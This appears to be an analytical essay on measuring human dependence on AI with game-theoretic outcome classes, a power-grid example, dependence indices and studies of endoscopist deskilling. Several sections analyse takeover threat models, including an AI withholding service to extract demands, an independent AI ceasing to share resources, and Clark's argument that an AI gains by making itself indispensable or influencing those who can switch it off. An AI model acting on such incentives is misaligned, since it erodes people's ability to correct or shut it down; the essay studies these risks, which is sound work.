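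One example is a family deciding how to spend its savings. Ann wants a new kitchen, Bill wants a car and Charlie wants a trip to Disneyland. Whatever one person does not spend goes into a common pool. Ann can buy a kitchen and leave enough money for either a car or a trip, which is written as [Ann](kitchen; car, trip). Each outcome after the semicolon must remain possible, but the others may not be able to have all of them at once. If Ann buys an expensive kitchen, the rest of the family cannot afford both a mid-priced car and a trip.

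Unlike Wang's operator for full inability, this one adds expressive power, but its theory is less settled. Goranko and Enqvist presented a complete set of axioms in 2018, but Chen and colleagues report that completeness is established only for two agents, which is enough for one human party and one AI. They treat the general case as open.

In *Inquisitive Action Logic*, Ciardelli (2026) instead starts by asking which aspects of a result an agent determines. Suppose Alice moulds a clay animal while Bob picks a colour for it without looking. Alice determines the animal's shape, and Bob determines its colour. If Charlie asked for a red cat and gets a blue one, Charlie should complain to Bob.

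On Ciardelli's definition, an agent determines whether x happens if two conditions hold:

1. Whether x happens is not settled in advance.
2. Once the agent has chosen an action, it is settled, whichever action that was.

Determining whether x happens is stronger than having full control of it. If each of an agent's actions guarantees either x or ¬x, and the outcome is not fixed in advance, then some action guarantees x and another guarantees ¬x, so the agent has full control. But an agent with full control may also have an action that guarantees neither. The senior robot has full control of the gate in both versions, but it determines whether the gate is open only in the version where delegation is broken.

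Ciardelli also worked out which combinations of actual powers are possible for individual agents. For humans and an AI, a list of actual powers for each party comes from some game exactly when three conditions hold:

- Each party has at least one action.
- The two lists cover the same results overall.
- Every set on the humans' list shares at least one result with every set on the AI's list.

A designer can use these conditions to test a proposed division of power. Suppose the designer wants one human action to leave only "open" possible and one AI action to leave only "closed" possible. No game can include both actions, because the sets {open} and {closed} have no result in common. The designer could instead give humans the sets {open}, {closed} and {open, closed}, and give the AI only {open, closed}. These lists meet all three conditions, and the gate with working delegation has exactly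 these powers.

Ciardelli's conditions cover any number of individual agents but not the powers of groups. Chen and colleagues have since found conditions for groups of any size. However, for the case where separate coalitions can always carry out their actions together, Chen and colleagues can state the conditions only in terms of abstract records of everyone's actions.

The difference between control and determination also matters for containment, because humans with full control of a critical fact may still have an action that hands the decision to the AI. The AI cannot settle the fact against their will, even if it predicts their choices, but someone could take that action by mistake or under pressure. To rule out such an action, a designer would have to make [H](⊤; x, ¬x) false, so that every human action settles whether x happens.

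That rule would be reasonable for a dangerous valve but poor if applied to every outcome. In the electricity game, it would forbid delegating, which is the town's only way to get fast service.

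## Measuring dependence by the movement of outcomes

If the people in a town forget how to run its grid by hand, "power on" moves from human-forceable to AI-blockable. We could measure human dependence on AI by counting such moves. However, the four classes leave out what the dependent party wants, which is part of how sociologists and AI researchers define dependence.

### Goals, alternatives and missing abilities

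Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, called one party dependent on another if the other can help it achieve its goals. The dependence grows with how much the party wants to achieve those goals and shrinks if it can achieve them without the other. For example, people who need a loan to build a house depend more on a lender if they badly want the house, and less if other lenders would supply the money. Emerson considered how exactly these two factors combine an empirical question, but added that any assessment of dependence must include what the party would have to give up to use the alternatives.

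In Emerson's account, A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. Power therefore belongs to a relationship rather than to a person or group, and each party can have power over the other. Emerson called the difference between their power a *power advantage*.

*Dependence Relations among Autonomous Agents* (Castelfranchi, Miceli and Cesta, 1992) developed a computational theory of dependence that became influential in research on *multi-agent systems*, in which several programs or robots act in a shared environment. *Dependence Theory via Game Theory* (Grossi and Turrini, 2010) quotes the 1992 paper's definition: x depends on y for an act that would help realise a state p if p is one of x's goals, x cannot realise p, and y can.

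Read strictly, "able" would mean that y can realise p alone. Grossi and Turrini also describe the relation more loosely, as a case where x cannot achieve the goal without some appropriate action by y. In the bracket notation, humans then depend on the AI for x if three conditions hold:

- x is a human goal.
- Humans cannot force x: ¬[H]x.
- Humans and the AI can reach x together: [HA]x.

An outcome x meets the last two conditions exactly when it is AI-blockable or undetermined. Its class therefore shows whether humans need a suitable choice by the AI to be sure of x, but not whether they want x. In the original electricity game, a blackout also meets both conditions, but we would not say that the town depends on the AI for blackouts, because the town does not want them.

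### Dependence in a laboratory

Researchers often draw these relations as a *dependence network*. *Contextual and Possibilistic Reasoning for Coalition Formation* (Bikakis and Caire, 2020) describes Rosaria Conte and Jaime Sichman's version as a directed graph whose nodes are agents and actions. Each edge from an agent to an action is labeled with the goal the action serves.

Sichman (1998), in *DEPINT*, illustrates such a network with a laboratory of five researchers. Agent 6, a telecommunications expert, has three goals:

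- Agent 6 can write a telecommunications paper alone, and is therefore *autonomous* for that goal.
- Agent 6 has to review a signal-processing paper but needs agent 7 to analyse it.
- Agent 6 also has to review a software-engineering paper, which nobody in the laboratory can analyse.

Sichman labels both reviews "dependent" because agent 6 cannot complete either one alone. But the second review is unachievable, so agent 6 has no one to depend on for it. The four classes separate the two cases by classifying an outcome that nobody can bring about as unreachable.

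Agent 8 wants to write a paper but has no plan for doing so, and counts as neither autonomous nor dependent. Forcing, by contrast, requires only that a strategy exists, whether or not anyone knows it. For example, a town whose last operator has left may still have a working manual switch in a locked cupboard. "Power on" is then human-forceable if the model includes using the switch, even if no one remembers it.

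Pistolesi and Modesti (2001), in *Complexity and State-transitions in Social Dependence Networks*, say that x depends on y if x lacks an action or resource needed for a goal and y has it. This remains true if a third party has it too, so x can depend on y even when y cannot block x's goal. For example, agent 5 cannot typeset papers and so depends on agents 6 and 7, who both can. But agent 6 cannot block agent 5's paper, because agent 7 could typeset it instead. Similarly, a town with three competing AI providers may depend on each of them in this sense, although none of them can cut off its power alone.

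### Dependence as a favour

Grossi and Turrini wanted to express dependence in terms of game theory. They start with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
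| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Under this definition, player i depends on player j for a combination of strategies if j's strategy is the best one for i, given what everyone else is doing. If both players cooperate, each depends on the other, because each gives up a better payoff as a favour. If both defect, neither depends on the other. If only Column cooperates, Row depends on Column but Column does not depend on Row.

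A combination is *reciprocal* if the players can be sorted into groups whose members depend on one another in a cycle. Grossi and Turrini prove that a combination is reciprocal exactly when it would be an equilibrium after some exchange of strategies between players. They illustrate this with two horsemen competing for a $100 prize that goes to the owner of the slower horse. Each rides as slowly as possible, so the race never finishes. If they swap horses, each has a reason to ride the rival's horse fast, so that their own horse loses.

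This definition requires preferences, because without them nothing counts as a favour. But a player can count as dependent without needing the favour. Suppose the town prefers fast service to slow service and slow service to a blackout. If it operates the grid manually, it gets slow service whatever the AI does, so all the AI's choices are equally good for the town. By the definition, the town then depends on the AI for slow service, even though the town can force slow service alone.

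*Dependence in games and dependence games* (Grossi and Turrini, 2011) also uses dependence to change what coalitions can force. In a *dependence game*, a coalition can force an outcome only through reciprocal dependence. The two prisoners can ordinarily force any cell of the table by acting together, but in the dependence game they cannot force the cell where only Row defects, because Column would get nothing in return for cooperating.

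This excludes results that both parties could reach but would never agree on. But applying it to humans and an AI would require knowing the AI's preferences, which may be much harder to establish than its available actions. It is therefore simpler to define the classes without preferences and add only the humans' goals.

### The electricity game in three stages

Suppose the town's situation changes twice. At stage 1, the town can still operate the grid by hand. By stage 2, it has lost the skill, so manual operation causes a blackout. By stage 3, the AI controls the grid completely, and the humans' choice no longer affects the result.

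| Stage | Human choice | AI runs | AI withholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | operate manually | slow service | slow service |
| 1 | delegate | fast service | blackout |
| 2 | operate manually | blackout | blackout |
| 2 | delegate | fast service | blackout |
| 3 | operate manually | fast service | blackout |
| 3 | delegate | fast service | blackout |

Three results can be combined into eight sets. Six of these, all except the empty set and the set of all three, are non-trivial outcomes that we can classify at each stage. "Power on" is the same outcome as "slow or fast service".

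| Outcome | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| slow service | human-forceable | unreachable | unreachable |
| fast service | both-needed | both-needed | AI-controlled |
| blackout | both-needed | human-forceable | AI-controlled |
| power on | human-forceable | both-needed | AI-controlled |
| slow service or blackout | human-forceable | human-forceable | AI-controlled |
| fast service or blackout | human-forceable | human-forceable | human-forceable |

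Both-needed and AI-controlled outcomes are the two kinds of AI-blockable outcome, so the totals are:

| Class | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-forceable | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| AI-blockable | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Unreachable | 0 | 1 | 1 |

At stage 2, the AI can block "power on" by withholding, since both results in that column are blackouts. It cannot force "power on", because the humans can still choose manual operation and cause a blackout. At stage 3, the AI can force "power on" by running the grid, or force a blackout by withholding.

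The number of AI-blockable outcomes stays at two between stages 1 and 2, even though the town can no longer guarantee the outcome it cares about most. "Power on" has joined the class, but "blackout" has left it, because humans can now cause a blackout by trying to operate the grid themselves. Being able to cause a blackout has the same weight in the count as being able to keep the power on.

The number of human-forceable outcomes falls from four to three, which is at least the right direction. But it is still one at stage 3, even though the remaining outcome, "fast service or a blackout", will happen whatever anyone does and so gives the town no power.

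### Gains with strings and lost leverage

Before the town had an AI, it could only operate the grid manually and get slow service. Fast service was unreachable. When the AI arrived, fast service and the blackout both became AI-blockable, so the number of AI-blockable outcomes rose from zero to two. The town could still force slow service. It had gained an option, although one the AI can withdraw, so the increase is not a loss.

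Later events can turn such a gain into a loss. The town may stop training operators because fast service is so reliable, which leads to stage 2. It may also buy machines that need fast service. Its dependence then grows in Emerson's sense, because it has more invested in fast service. Measuring only movement between classes would miss this growth, because no outcome changes class.

"Power on" is AI-blockable at both stage 2 and stage 3, and humans cannot force it at either. At stage 2, however, the AI needs humans to delegate, and they can refuse. If the AI, or the company that operates it, wants the grid to run, the town can ask for something in return. At stage 3, the town loses this leverage. It also loses the ability to shut down the grid, which might matter if the AI were using the power for something dangerous.

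Refusing to delegate gives humans leverage only if the AI cares about the outcome. If the AI does not care whether the grid runs, refusing only hurts the town. The subclass "both-needed" therefore shows that humans may have leverage, but not how much.

The main kinds of movement are:

| From | To | Usual meaning for a desired outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| unreachable | AI-blockable | a gain with strings | fast service, when the AI arrives |
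| human-forceable | AI-blockable | lost independence | power on, at stage 2 |
| both-needed | AI-controlled | lost human leverage | power on, at stage 3 |
| AI-blockable | human-forceable | regained independence | power on, if the town trains a new crew |
| human-forceable | unreachable | a loss without dependence | slow service, at stage 2 |
| AI-blockable | unreachable | an end to dependence because help is no longer possible | fast service, if the AI breaks down for good |
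| undetermined | AI-controlled | the AI gains information | message passes, if the AI learns to see the humans' channel first |

Some of these meanings reverse when the outcome is unwanted. When "blackout" moves from both-needed to human-forceable, the AI can no longer stop the townspeople from causing one by mistake.

Emerson listed four ways an unequal relationship can become more balanced. The weaker party can find an alternative, as when the town trains a new crew, and this is the only one of the four that moves an outcome to a different class in this table. The weaker party can also come to care less about what the stronger party provides, which changes an outcome's importance but not its class. The other two ways make the stronger party more dependent, either because it comes to value something the weaker party provides or because it loses its own alternatives. To detect those, we would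 have to ask which of the AI's goals humans can block.

Emerson distinguished all four from *cost reduction*, in which the weaker party changes its values so that meeting the other's demands hurts less. A town might get used to an AI's conditions for running the grid, but it would be just as exposed to new ones.

### Why raw counts are unstable

The number of outcomes depends on how finely we describe the results. With k possible results, there are 2ᵏ − 2 non-trivial outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the European Economic Community could vote either on whether to adopt a border-protection scheme or on how many millions to spend on it. A yes-or-no vote has two non-trivial outcomes. If the budget can be any whole number of millions from 0 to 10, there are 2,046, including some that hardly anybody would care about, such as "3, 7 or 8 million".

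The problem remains if we use proportions. At stage 1 of the electricity game, all six outcomes are reachable and two (33%) are AI-blockable. The finer description, which records whether the AI was running during slow service, has 14 non-trivial outcomes, of which six are human-forceable, six AI-blockable and two undetermined. The AI-blockable share rises to 43%, although nobody's options have changed.

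In the original description, losing the ability to operate the grid manually raises the share only from 33% to 40%. A change of labels can therefore affect this index more than the loss of the town's only backup. The share also rises for the wrong reason. The AI can still block two outcomes, but slow service has become unreachable, which leaves five reachable outcomes instead of six.

A useful measure has to start with a list of named outcomes that people care about, ideally with a weight for each. The weights correspond to the investment in Emerson's definition. Splitting "slow service" into two results then doesn't change the measure, as long as "power on" still includes both and keeps its weight.

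### Candidate indices

Suppose the town gives "power on" a weight of 70% and "fast service" 30%. The *weighted share* is the weight of the AI-blockable outcomes divided by the weight of all reachable ones. At stage 1, only fast service is AI-blockable, so the weighted share is 30%. At stages 2 and 3 it is 100%.

This index reflects the loss of manual skill but not the loss of leverage at stage 3. It also depends on the weights, and the town's residents may dispute those. A hospital might give almost all the weight to "power on", while a factory might care mainly about fast service.

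Dividing by the weight of reachable outcomes also fails when no named outcome is reachable. If the AI breaks down permanently after stage 2, for example, the index becomes 0 divided by 0. Dividing by the total weight of all named outcomes instead gives 0%, but the town no longer depends on the AI only because it can no longer get power. A low score is therefore desirable only if humans can force the outcomes themselves.

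A different index is 1 − v(x), where v(x) is the highest probability of x that humans can guarantee by randomizing. For "power on", the index is 0 at stage 1 and 1 at stages 2 and 3. Unlike the weighted share, it also gives undetermined outcomes a score. In the channel game, for example, "the message passes" scores 1/2 with two channels and 9/10 with ten.

But one minus the value is also 1 for every unreachable outcome. It therefore gives fast service the maximum score even before the town has an AI, and the score doesn't change when the AI makes fast service possible. Subtracting the value from what the two parties can achieve together corrects this. Let r(x) be 1 if x is jointly reachable and 0 otherwise, and let w(x) be the weight of x, with all weights adding up to 1. The combined index is

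D = Σ w(x) × (r(x) − v(x)),

where the sum runs over all named outcomes. In finite games where each party acts once, a human-forceable outcome contributes 1 − 1 = 0, an unreachable one contributes 0 − 0 = 0, and an AI-blockable one contributes its full weight. Undetermined outcomes contribute part of their weight. D is thus the weighted share, with total weight in the denominator, extended to undetermined outcomes. For the town it is 0% before the AI arrives, then 30%, 100% and 100% at the three stages.

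D still does not distinguish stage 2 from stage 3. The simplest remedy is to report a second number, the weight of AI-controlled outcomes, which is 0% in stages 1 and 2 and 100% in stage 3. Combining the two numbers would require deciding how to weigh leverage against independence, which the game form does not determine.

D also ignores how hard the alternatives are to use, which Emerson wanted to include. At stage 1, "power on" counts as human-forceable whether manual operation takes 20 people or half the town. We can include this difficulty by naming more specific outcomes, such as "power on with at most 20 people operating the grid", with further versions for 50 and 200 people. As the town's skills decline, these outcomes would become AI-blockable one after another, and the index would rise long before manual operation became impossible.

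### Measures from networks and payoffs

In related work, Pistolesi and Modesti simulated random communities of agents with goals and abilities, and searched for closed groups whose members could all get something from one another. They measured a community's *structural complexity* by dividing the number of links in such groups by the number of agents. The correlation between structural complexity and the agents' average satisfaction was 0.637.

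The positive correlation is unsurprising because an agent's satisfaction was calculated as the number of its links divided by the number of its goals, so the result is weak evidence that interdependence is good for agents. The measure also counts only links in closed groups. A town that needs an AI but has nothing to offer it would add no links, even though this is the most one-sided kind of dependence.

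*Mapping Power Relations* (De Luca, 2025) measures how much of one player's possible range of payoffs another player controls. To score player i's influence over player j, it subtracts what j gets when i tries to harm j from what j gets when i tries to help j. It then divides the result by the gap between j's payoffs when everyone tries to help j and when everyone tries to harm j. A score of 1 means i is a dictator over j's welfare, and 0 means i has no influence on it.

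We can apply this to the town by giving fast service a payoff of 3, slow service 2 and a blackout 1. At stage 1, the town gets fast service with a helpful AI and slow service with a hostile one, because it will operate the grid itself if the AI is hostile. The payoffs differ by 1 out of a possible 2, so the score is 1/2. At stages 2 and 3, the town gets fast service with a helpful AI and a blackout with a hostile one, so the score is 1.

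This calculation assumes that the town pursues its own interests. De Luca also proposes a version that averages over all attitudes the other players might have. Suppose the AI has no payoff of its own at stake. The town then tries to help itself under half of the attitudes and to harm itself under the other half:

| Stage | Difference the AI makes if the town helps itself | If the town harms itself | Averaged score |
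|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The averaged score is the same at stages 1 and 2. Losing manual skill makes the AI more important to a town that wants power, but less important to one that wants a blackout, and the two effects cancel out. The raw count failed at stage 2 for much the same reason.

De Luca designed the averaging to avoid arbitrary choices. An earlier measure by Görlach and Motz compares outcomes under different preferences and lets the researcher decide which preferences are relevant. De Luca criticises that discretion and instead averages over the full range of attitudes towards oneself and others. But including them all is also a choice, and here it gives a town's wish to harm itself as much influence on the result as its wish to have power.

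The indices give quite different pictures of the same three stages:

| Index | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-blockable share of reachable outcomes | 33% | 40% | 80% |
| Weighted share | 30% | 100% | 100% |
| One minus the value of "power on" | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Weight of AI-controlled outcomes | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| De Luca's index, town pursues its own interests | 50% | 100% | 100% |
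| De Luca's index, averaged over attitudes | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The weighted share and the weight of AI-controlled outcomes are together the most informative measures for tracking dependence. The first responds to the loss of manual skill and the second to the loss of leverage. Using D instead of the weighted share makes a difference only if the parties act at the same time or hide their choices, or if some named outcomes are unreachable.

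### The power to block and the will to block

An AI that can block an outcome may not be inclined to. Suppose an AI has run one town's power grid for twenty years and has failed on only one day in a thousand, while a neighbouring town's own crew fails on one day in a hundred. The first town scores 100% for dependence and the second 0%, but the first has the more reliable supply.

Dependence concerns exposure, meaning what one party could lose if the other acted differently. Emerson defined power as a potential that exists even if the stronger party never uses it and becomes visible only when that party makes an unwelcome demand. *A mathematical theory of power* (De Luca, 2024) similarly separates *potential power*, the ability to make promises or threats, from *actual power*, the resulting change in someone's behaviour or welfare. The two often occur together, but neither guarantees the other.

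Exposure also covers failures that the AI does not choose. The AI might break down, an attacker might take control of it, or its owner might end the service. The "withholds" column of the table includes all of these cases.

This supports using the index to measure dependence, but not risk. To estimate risk, the town would also need to know how likely the AI is to withhold service and how much harm that would do. Bikakis and Caire make a similar distinction. Their networks record who depends on whom, and an extended version gives each dependence a degree of certainty between 0 and 1 to reflect doubt about whether the agents will carry out their tasks.

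Sichman's agents also separate ability from willingness. They do not assume others are benevolent, so an agent first works out who could help and then who might have a reason to. Agents 6 and 7 each need the other to analyse a paper, so both have a reason to agree to a swap. Sichman calls this *reciprocal dependence* because the two have different goals. If they needed each other for the same goal, it would be *mutual dependence*, which is a better basis for cooperation because neither has to trust the other to return a favour later.

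The structure of a relationship can affect a party's willingness to block. *Power Processes in Bargaining*, a theoretical article, treats power as a capability that comes from this structure and treats the use of power separately, as a matter of tactics. It proposes that parties use more hostile tactics and fewer conciliatory ones when their power is unequal than when it is equal, and that they use fewer hostile tactics when the total power in the relationship is greater. If this carried over to AI systems, the loss of leverage at stage 3 could make refusals or threats more likely as well as more damaging. But the theory is about bargaining between people, and an AI may have different reasons for its choices.

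The distinction between power and will is also less clear than the reply suggests, because the modeller has to decide which actions the AI has. If engineers install a lock that physically prevents the AI from withholding service, the "withholds" column disappears from the stage 3 table, fast service becomes certain, and D falls from 100% to 0%. If they only train the AI never to withhold service, the column should normally stay, because the AI still has access to the controls and the training might fail. A modeller who trusted the training enough to delete the column would also get 0%, even though the town would have no more control over its grid than before.

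## Evidence on humans and AI, 2025–2026

The electricity game assumes that the town loses its manual operators. Work from 2025 and 2026 bears on whether people are losing control of real outcomes in a similar way. Much of this work models what would follow if AI systems had certain abilities or aims. Observations are scarcer, and most measure how well people perform without AI rather than which outcomes they can guarantee.

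### Does mutual need protect people?

An AI that needs people has a reason to treat them well, even if it does not care about them. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models how long this protection would last.

Humans and an AI divide one unit of resources, with a share y going to humans. The humans' payoff is 1 − e^(−sy), where s is the productivity of the resources they hold. Before AI, humans had everything and s was 1, so their payoff was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. If AI raises s to 4, a quarter of the resources gives humans the same payoff, because 4 × 1/4 = 1. The share that gives humans the same payoff as before AI is the *break-even share*, b = 1/s.

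The AI's *independence*, θ, is the fraction of its productivity that it keeps without human labour, institutions and infrastructure. It ranges from 0, where the AI can produce nothing without people, to 1, where it does not need them. The *upkeep share*, m, is the minimum share needed to sustain the human contribution.

Suppose the AI gives resources to humans only when this pays. If it keeps everything and does without human help, it produces a fraction θ of its maximum output. If it gives humans a share y that covers upkeep, it produces 1 − y. The deal therefore benefits the AI only if y is below 1 − θ. Humans end up better off than before AI only if y is above b. Some share satisfies both parties exactly when

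θ < 1 − max(m, b).

With b at 1/4 and m at 1/10, θ must be below 3/4. At θ = 0.6, any human share between 25% and 40% leaves both sides better off. At θ = 0.8, the AI would give up less than 20% and humans need more than 25%, so no share benefits both. The AI's capability, meaning its output per unit of resources, does not affect the condition because it multiplies output by the same factor with or without human help.

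Mohseni does not use the four classes, but the threshold corresponds to a change between two of their subclasses. While θ is below 3/4, the AI needs human help to produce at least 3/4 of its maximum, so that outcome is both-needed. Once θ reaches 3/4, the AI can achieve it alone or choose not to, so the outcome is AI-controlled. Giving humans their break-even share leaves the AI with exactly 3/4 of its maximum, so the deal stops being worthwhile for the AI once it can get that much alone. As θ rises, higher levels of output become AI-controlled. Humans can therefore lose their protection long before the AI can do everything alone.

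Even below the threshold, where the model shows that a good deal exists, humans may not get it. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power gives humans the larger of the upkeep share and what they would have without a deal. In the example, a share of 1/10 gives humans a payoff of about 0.33, roughly half of what they had before AI. They would accept this if a breakdown in bargaining would take away half of their earlier payoff. This can happen even when the AI depends completely on people.

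The threshold also treats humans as a single party. If several identical groups can supply what the AI needs, they undercut one another, and each gets only what it would have without a deal. An outcome can therefore be both-needed for humanity as a whole even though the AI doesn't need any particular group. Competition between AIs raises humans' share, but only as far as 1 − θ.

Humans might also have leverage because they can damage the AI's output if bargaining fails. Against a fully independent AI, with b at 1/4, they would need the ability to destroy more than a quarter of its maximum output. The AI would then do better if there were no humans, so the relationship would no longer be mutually beneficial.

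The remaining protection is an AI that cares about people. Mohseni gives the AI a payoff that weights human welfare by α and its own output by 1 − α. For a fully independent AI with b at 1/4, α must be at least 0.80 if the AI's capability is 10, and at least 0.975 if it is 100. These figures depend on the units, but the required α approaches 1 if extra resources become ever more valuable to the AI relative to their value to humans. An AI with modest goals would need a lower α.

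The model assumes, rather than shows, that independence will rise with capability. New kinds of human work might keep appearing, and θ might then never reach the threshold. An AI that could achieve its goals without taking anything from people might also leave them no worse off. Mohseni recommends monitoring how much of the labour, chips and power that AI uses still requires humans. One of the indices of dependence, the weight of AI-controlled outcomes, could track this for the outcomes people care about.

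### Institutions that needed people

The same reasoning may apply to institutions. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), as Mohseni summarises it, Jan Kulveit and coauthors argue that states, economies and cultures have served human interests partly because they relied on human labour and thought. Automation would remove that reliance. Mohseni adds, as a parallel from political science, that states which depend little on their citizens' taxes tend to be less accountable to them.

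A state needs the population's cooperation to raise enough revenue if most of that revenue comes from wages. If most of it comes from automated firms instead, the state and its AI systems can raise it without most people. The population then loses a way to block the state, even if everyone keeps the right to vote.

Putting all humans on one side of the game would hide this loss, because the officials who run the state are human too. In an example Mohseni computed, a small group controls the inputs that AI depends on. Even without any alignment, the group stays better off than before AI until the AI is almost independent. Everyone else needs a well-aligned AI much earlier.

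Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that disempowerment becomes permanent only when no realistic way back remains. Handing over decisions is not enough, because people may keep the right to decide, the means to replace an AI, and institutions that can reverse the arrangement. A classification can represent this by using longer time frames. In a town without operators, an AI may be able to block "power on tonight", but the humans can force "power on within two years" because they can train a new crew by themselves. Their disempowerment would be permanent only if they could no longer force the second outcome either.

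### A veto that nobody uses

People might also keep the ability to stop an AI but never use it. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, describes effective veto power as capacity multiplied by propensity. Capacity means that an off switch exists and someone can operate it, and propensity is the probability that they will use it.

Clark argues that many AIs would have a reason to reduce the second factor:

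1. Suppose an AI would achieve X of its goal, on average, if nobody intervened.
2. If humans intervene with probability v, and an intervention costs the AI an average of L, it can expect X − vL.
3. A lower v increases this amount whatever the goal is. If L is 50, for example, reducing v from 10% to 2% gains the AI 4.
4. The AI therefore benefits from reducing v whenever doing so costs less than the gain.

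An AI whose goal is human welfare cannot achieve it by getting rid of humanity. It might still gain from making itself indispensable or from influencing the few people who can switch it off. In the extreme case, humans would keep their formal authority, but it would have no practical effect.

A test of ability alone would miss this, because humans can force "the AI stops" as long as the switch works, however unlikely they are to use it. Testing a more specific outcome can at least reveal that the AI has become indispensable. In the electricity game, humans can force "the AI stops and the power stays on" while the town has its operators, but the outcome is unreachable once the town has lost them. Influence is harder to detect because the people at the switch still have all their strategies, so no outcome changes class.

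Counting how often people use the switch would not settle the matter either, because they may leave a well-behaved AI running when they have no reason to stop it. Clark notes that such an AI has little to gain from managing the veto, since v is already close to zero.

The argument also applies only to AIs that see no benefit in being corrected, and Clark says how common such AIs are is contested. An AI that expects its overseers to catch its mistakes may do better with the veto than without it. The argument therefore identifies a possible incentive but does not show that existing systems act on it.

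### Power given expected behaviour

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose that an AI should aim to increase human power. For each goal a person might have, they calculate the probability of attaining it, discounted for delay. The calculation uses the AI's actual policy and a model of how people behave, whereas forcing an outcome requires success against every strategy the AI could adopt. They then combine these probabilities into one score, measured in bits. Someone who can choose with certainty among k goals has log₂ k bits of power.

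To apply this to the three stages of the electricity game, we assume the AI always runs the grid, treat the three results as the possible goals, and ignore delay.

| Stage | Results the town can choose with certainty | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | slow service, fast service | 1 bit |
| 2 | fast service, blackout | 1 bit |
| 3 | fast service | 0 bits |

The score reflects the loss of choice at stage 3 but not the loss of manual skill at stage 2. Heitzig and Potham avoid assuming which goals people have, so in the score, the new ability to cause a blackout offsets the lost ability to provide slow service. The same offset occurred in the raw count of AI-blockable outcomes.

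The calculation also gives "power on" a probability of 1 at every stage, because the AI always runs the grid. It therefore takes into account how an AI is likely to behave, which forcing has been criticised for ignoring. But the result depends on predicting the AI's behaviour correctly, and an error in that prediction would not show up in the score.

Chin and colleagues, whose definition of control covers setting goals as well as achieving them, list four requirements for it:

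- People can set and revise their goals.
- They can sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene.
- They have enough capacity to deal with disturbances.
- The parts of the system they rely on have sufficiently compatible goals.

The second requirement shows how a model could overstate human power. A town with a working manual switch may not know when to use it if the town learns about failures only from the AI. The model should then exclude any human strategy that depends on information the town does not have.

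### Endoscopists without AI

To show that an outcome has moved from human-forceable to AI-blockable, a study would have to establish that people could once secure it alone, that they no longer can even if they try, and that they can secure it with an AI's help, which someone or something could withhold. A fall in unassisted performance is relevant to the second condition but does not prove it.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, a bowel examination in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detecting AI in late 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the AI was on. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction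 with those done without it in the three months after.

Nineteen experienced endoscopists carried out 1,443 of these unassisted examinations. The share in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained significant after adjustment for patients' age, sex and reason for referral. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that routine use of AI may make doctors less motivated and focused when it is off. They also cite an experiment in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support.

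The study's design does not rule out other explanations. It compared different patients in the two periods and did not assign them at random. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed capacity for other patients and nearly doubled the number of examinations in the second period. The two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls, which could partly reflect a return to more typical results. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

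Whether the fall counts as a change of class depends on the standard we set. In the second period, endoscopists with AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations. Taking the three rates at face value, we can compare them with different targets:

| Target rate | Without AI, before (28.4%) | Without AI, after (22.4%) | With AI (25.3%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | met | met | met |
| 25% | met | missed | met |
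| 30% | missed | missed | missed |

Only the 25% target gives the pattern we would expect if the outcome had become AI-blockable. That target is arbitrary, and chance could easily explain the 2.9-point gap between examinations with and without AI in the second period. The rates also measure how the endoscopists performed, not the best they could do. If they paid less attention because they expected the AI back the next day, they might recover once it was permanently removed. The study therefore suggests that performance fell, but it does not establish that the outcome changed class.

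A Norwegian trial came closer to testing what doctors can do when AI is withdrawn. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The trial measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

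| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After AI was removed, neither group's rate differed significantly from its rate before AI. The inexperienced group's apparent gain almost vanished once the analysis adjusted for differences between individual endoscopists. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days.

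The trial cannot rule out a modest loss of skill. For the experienced group, the 95% confidence interval for the odds of finding a polyp after AI was removed ran from 24% lower to 12% higher than before AI was introduced. These doctors' detection rate had not risen with AI, so they may never have relied on it. Some of the inexperienced doctors carried out fewer than 30 examinations after AI was removed, and the others may have improved through practice. Still, the trial provides no evidence that doctors lost control of polyp detection.

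Other evidence is limited. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of clinicians losing skills only in the Polish study. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the results of a longer colonoscopy study reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues report that detection without AI did not decline in that study, but the study lasted three years, so growing experience could have hidden a loss.

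### Losing access to ChatGPT

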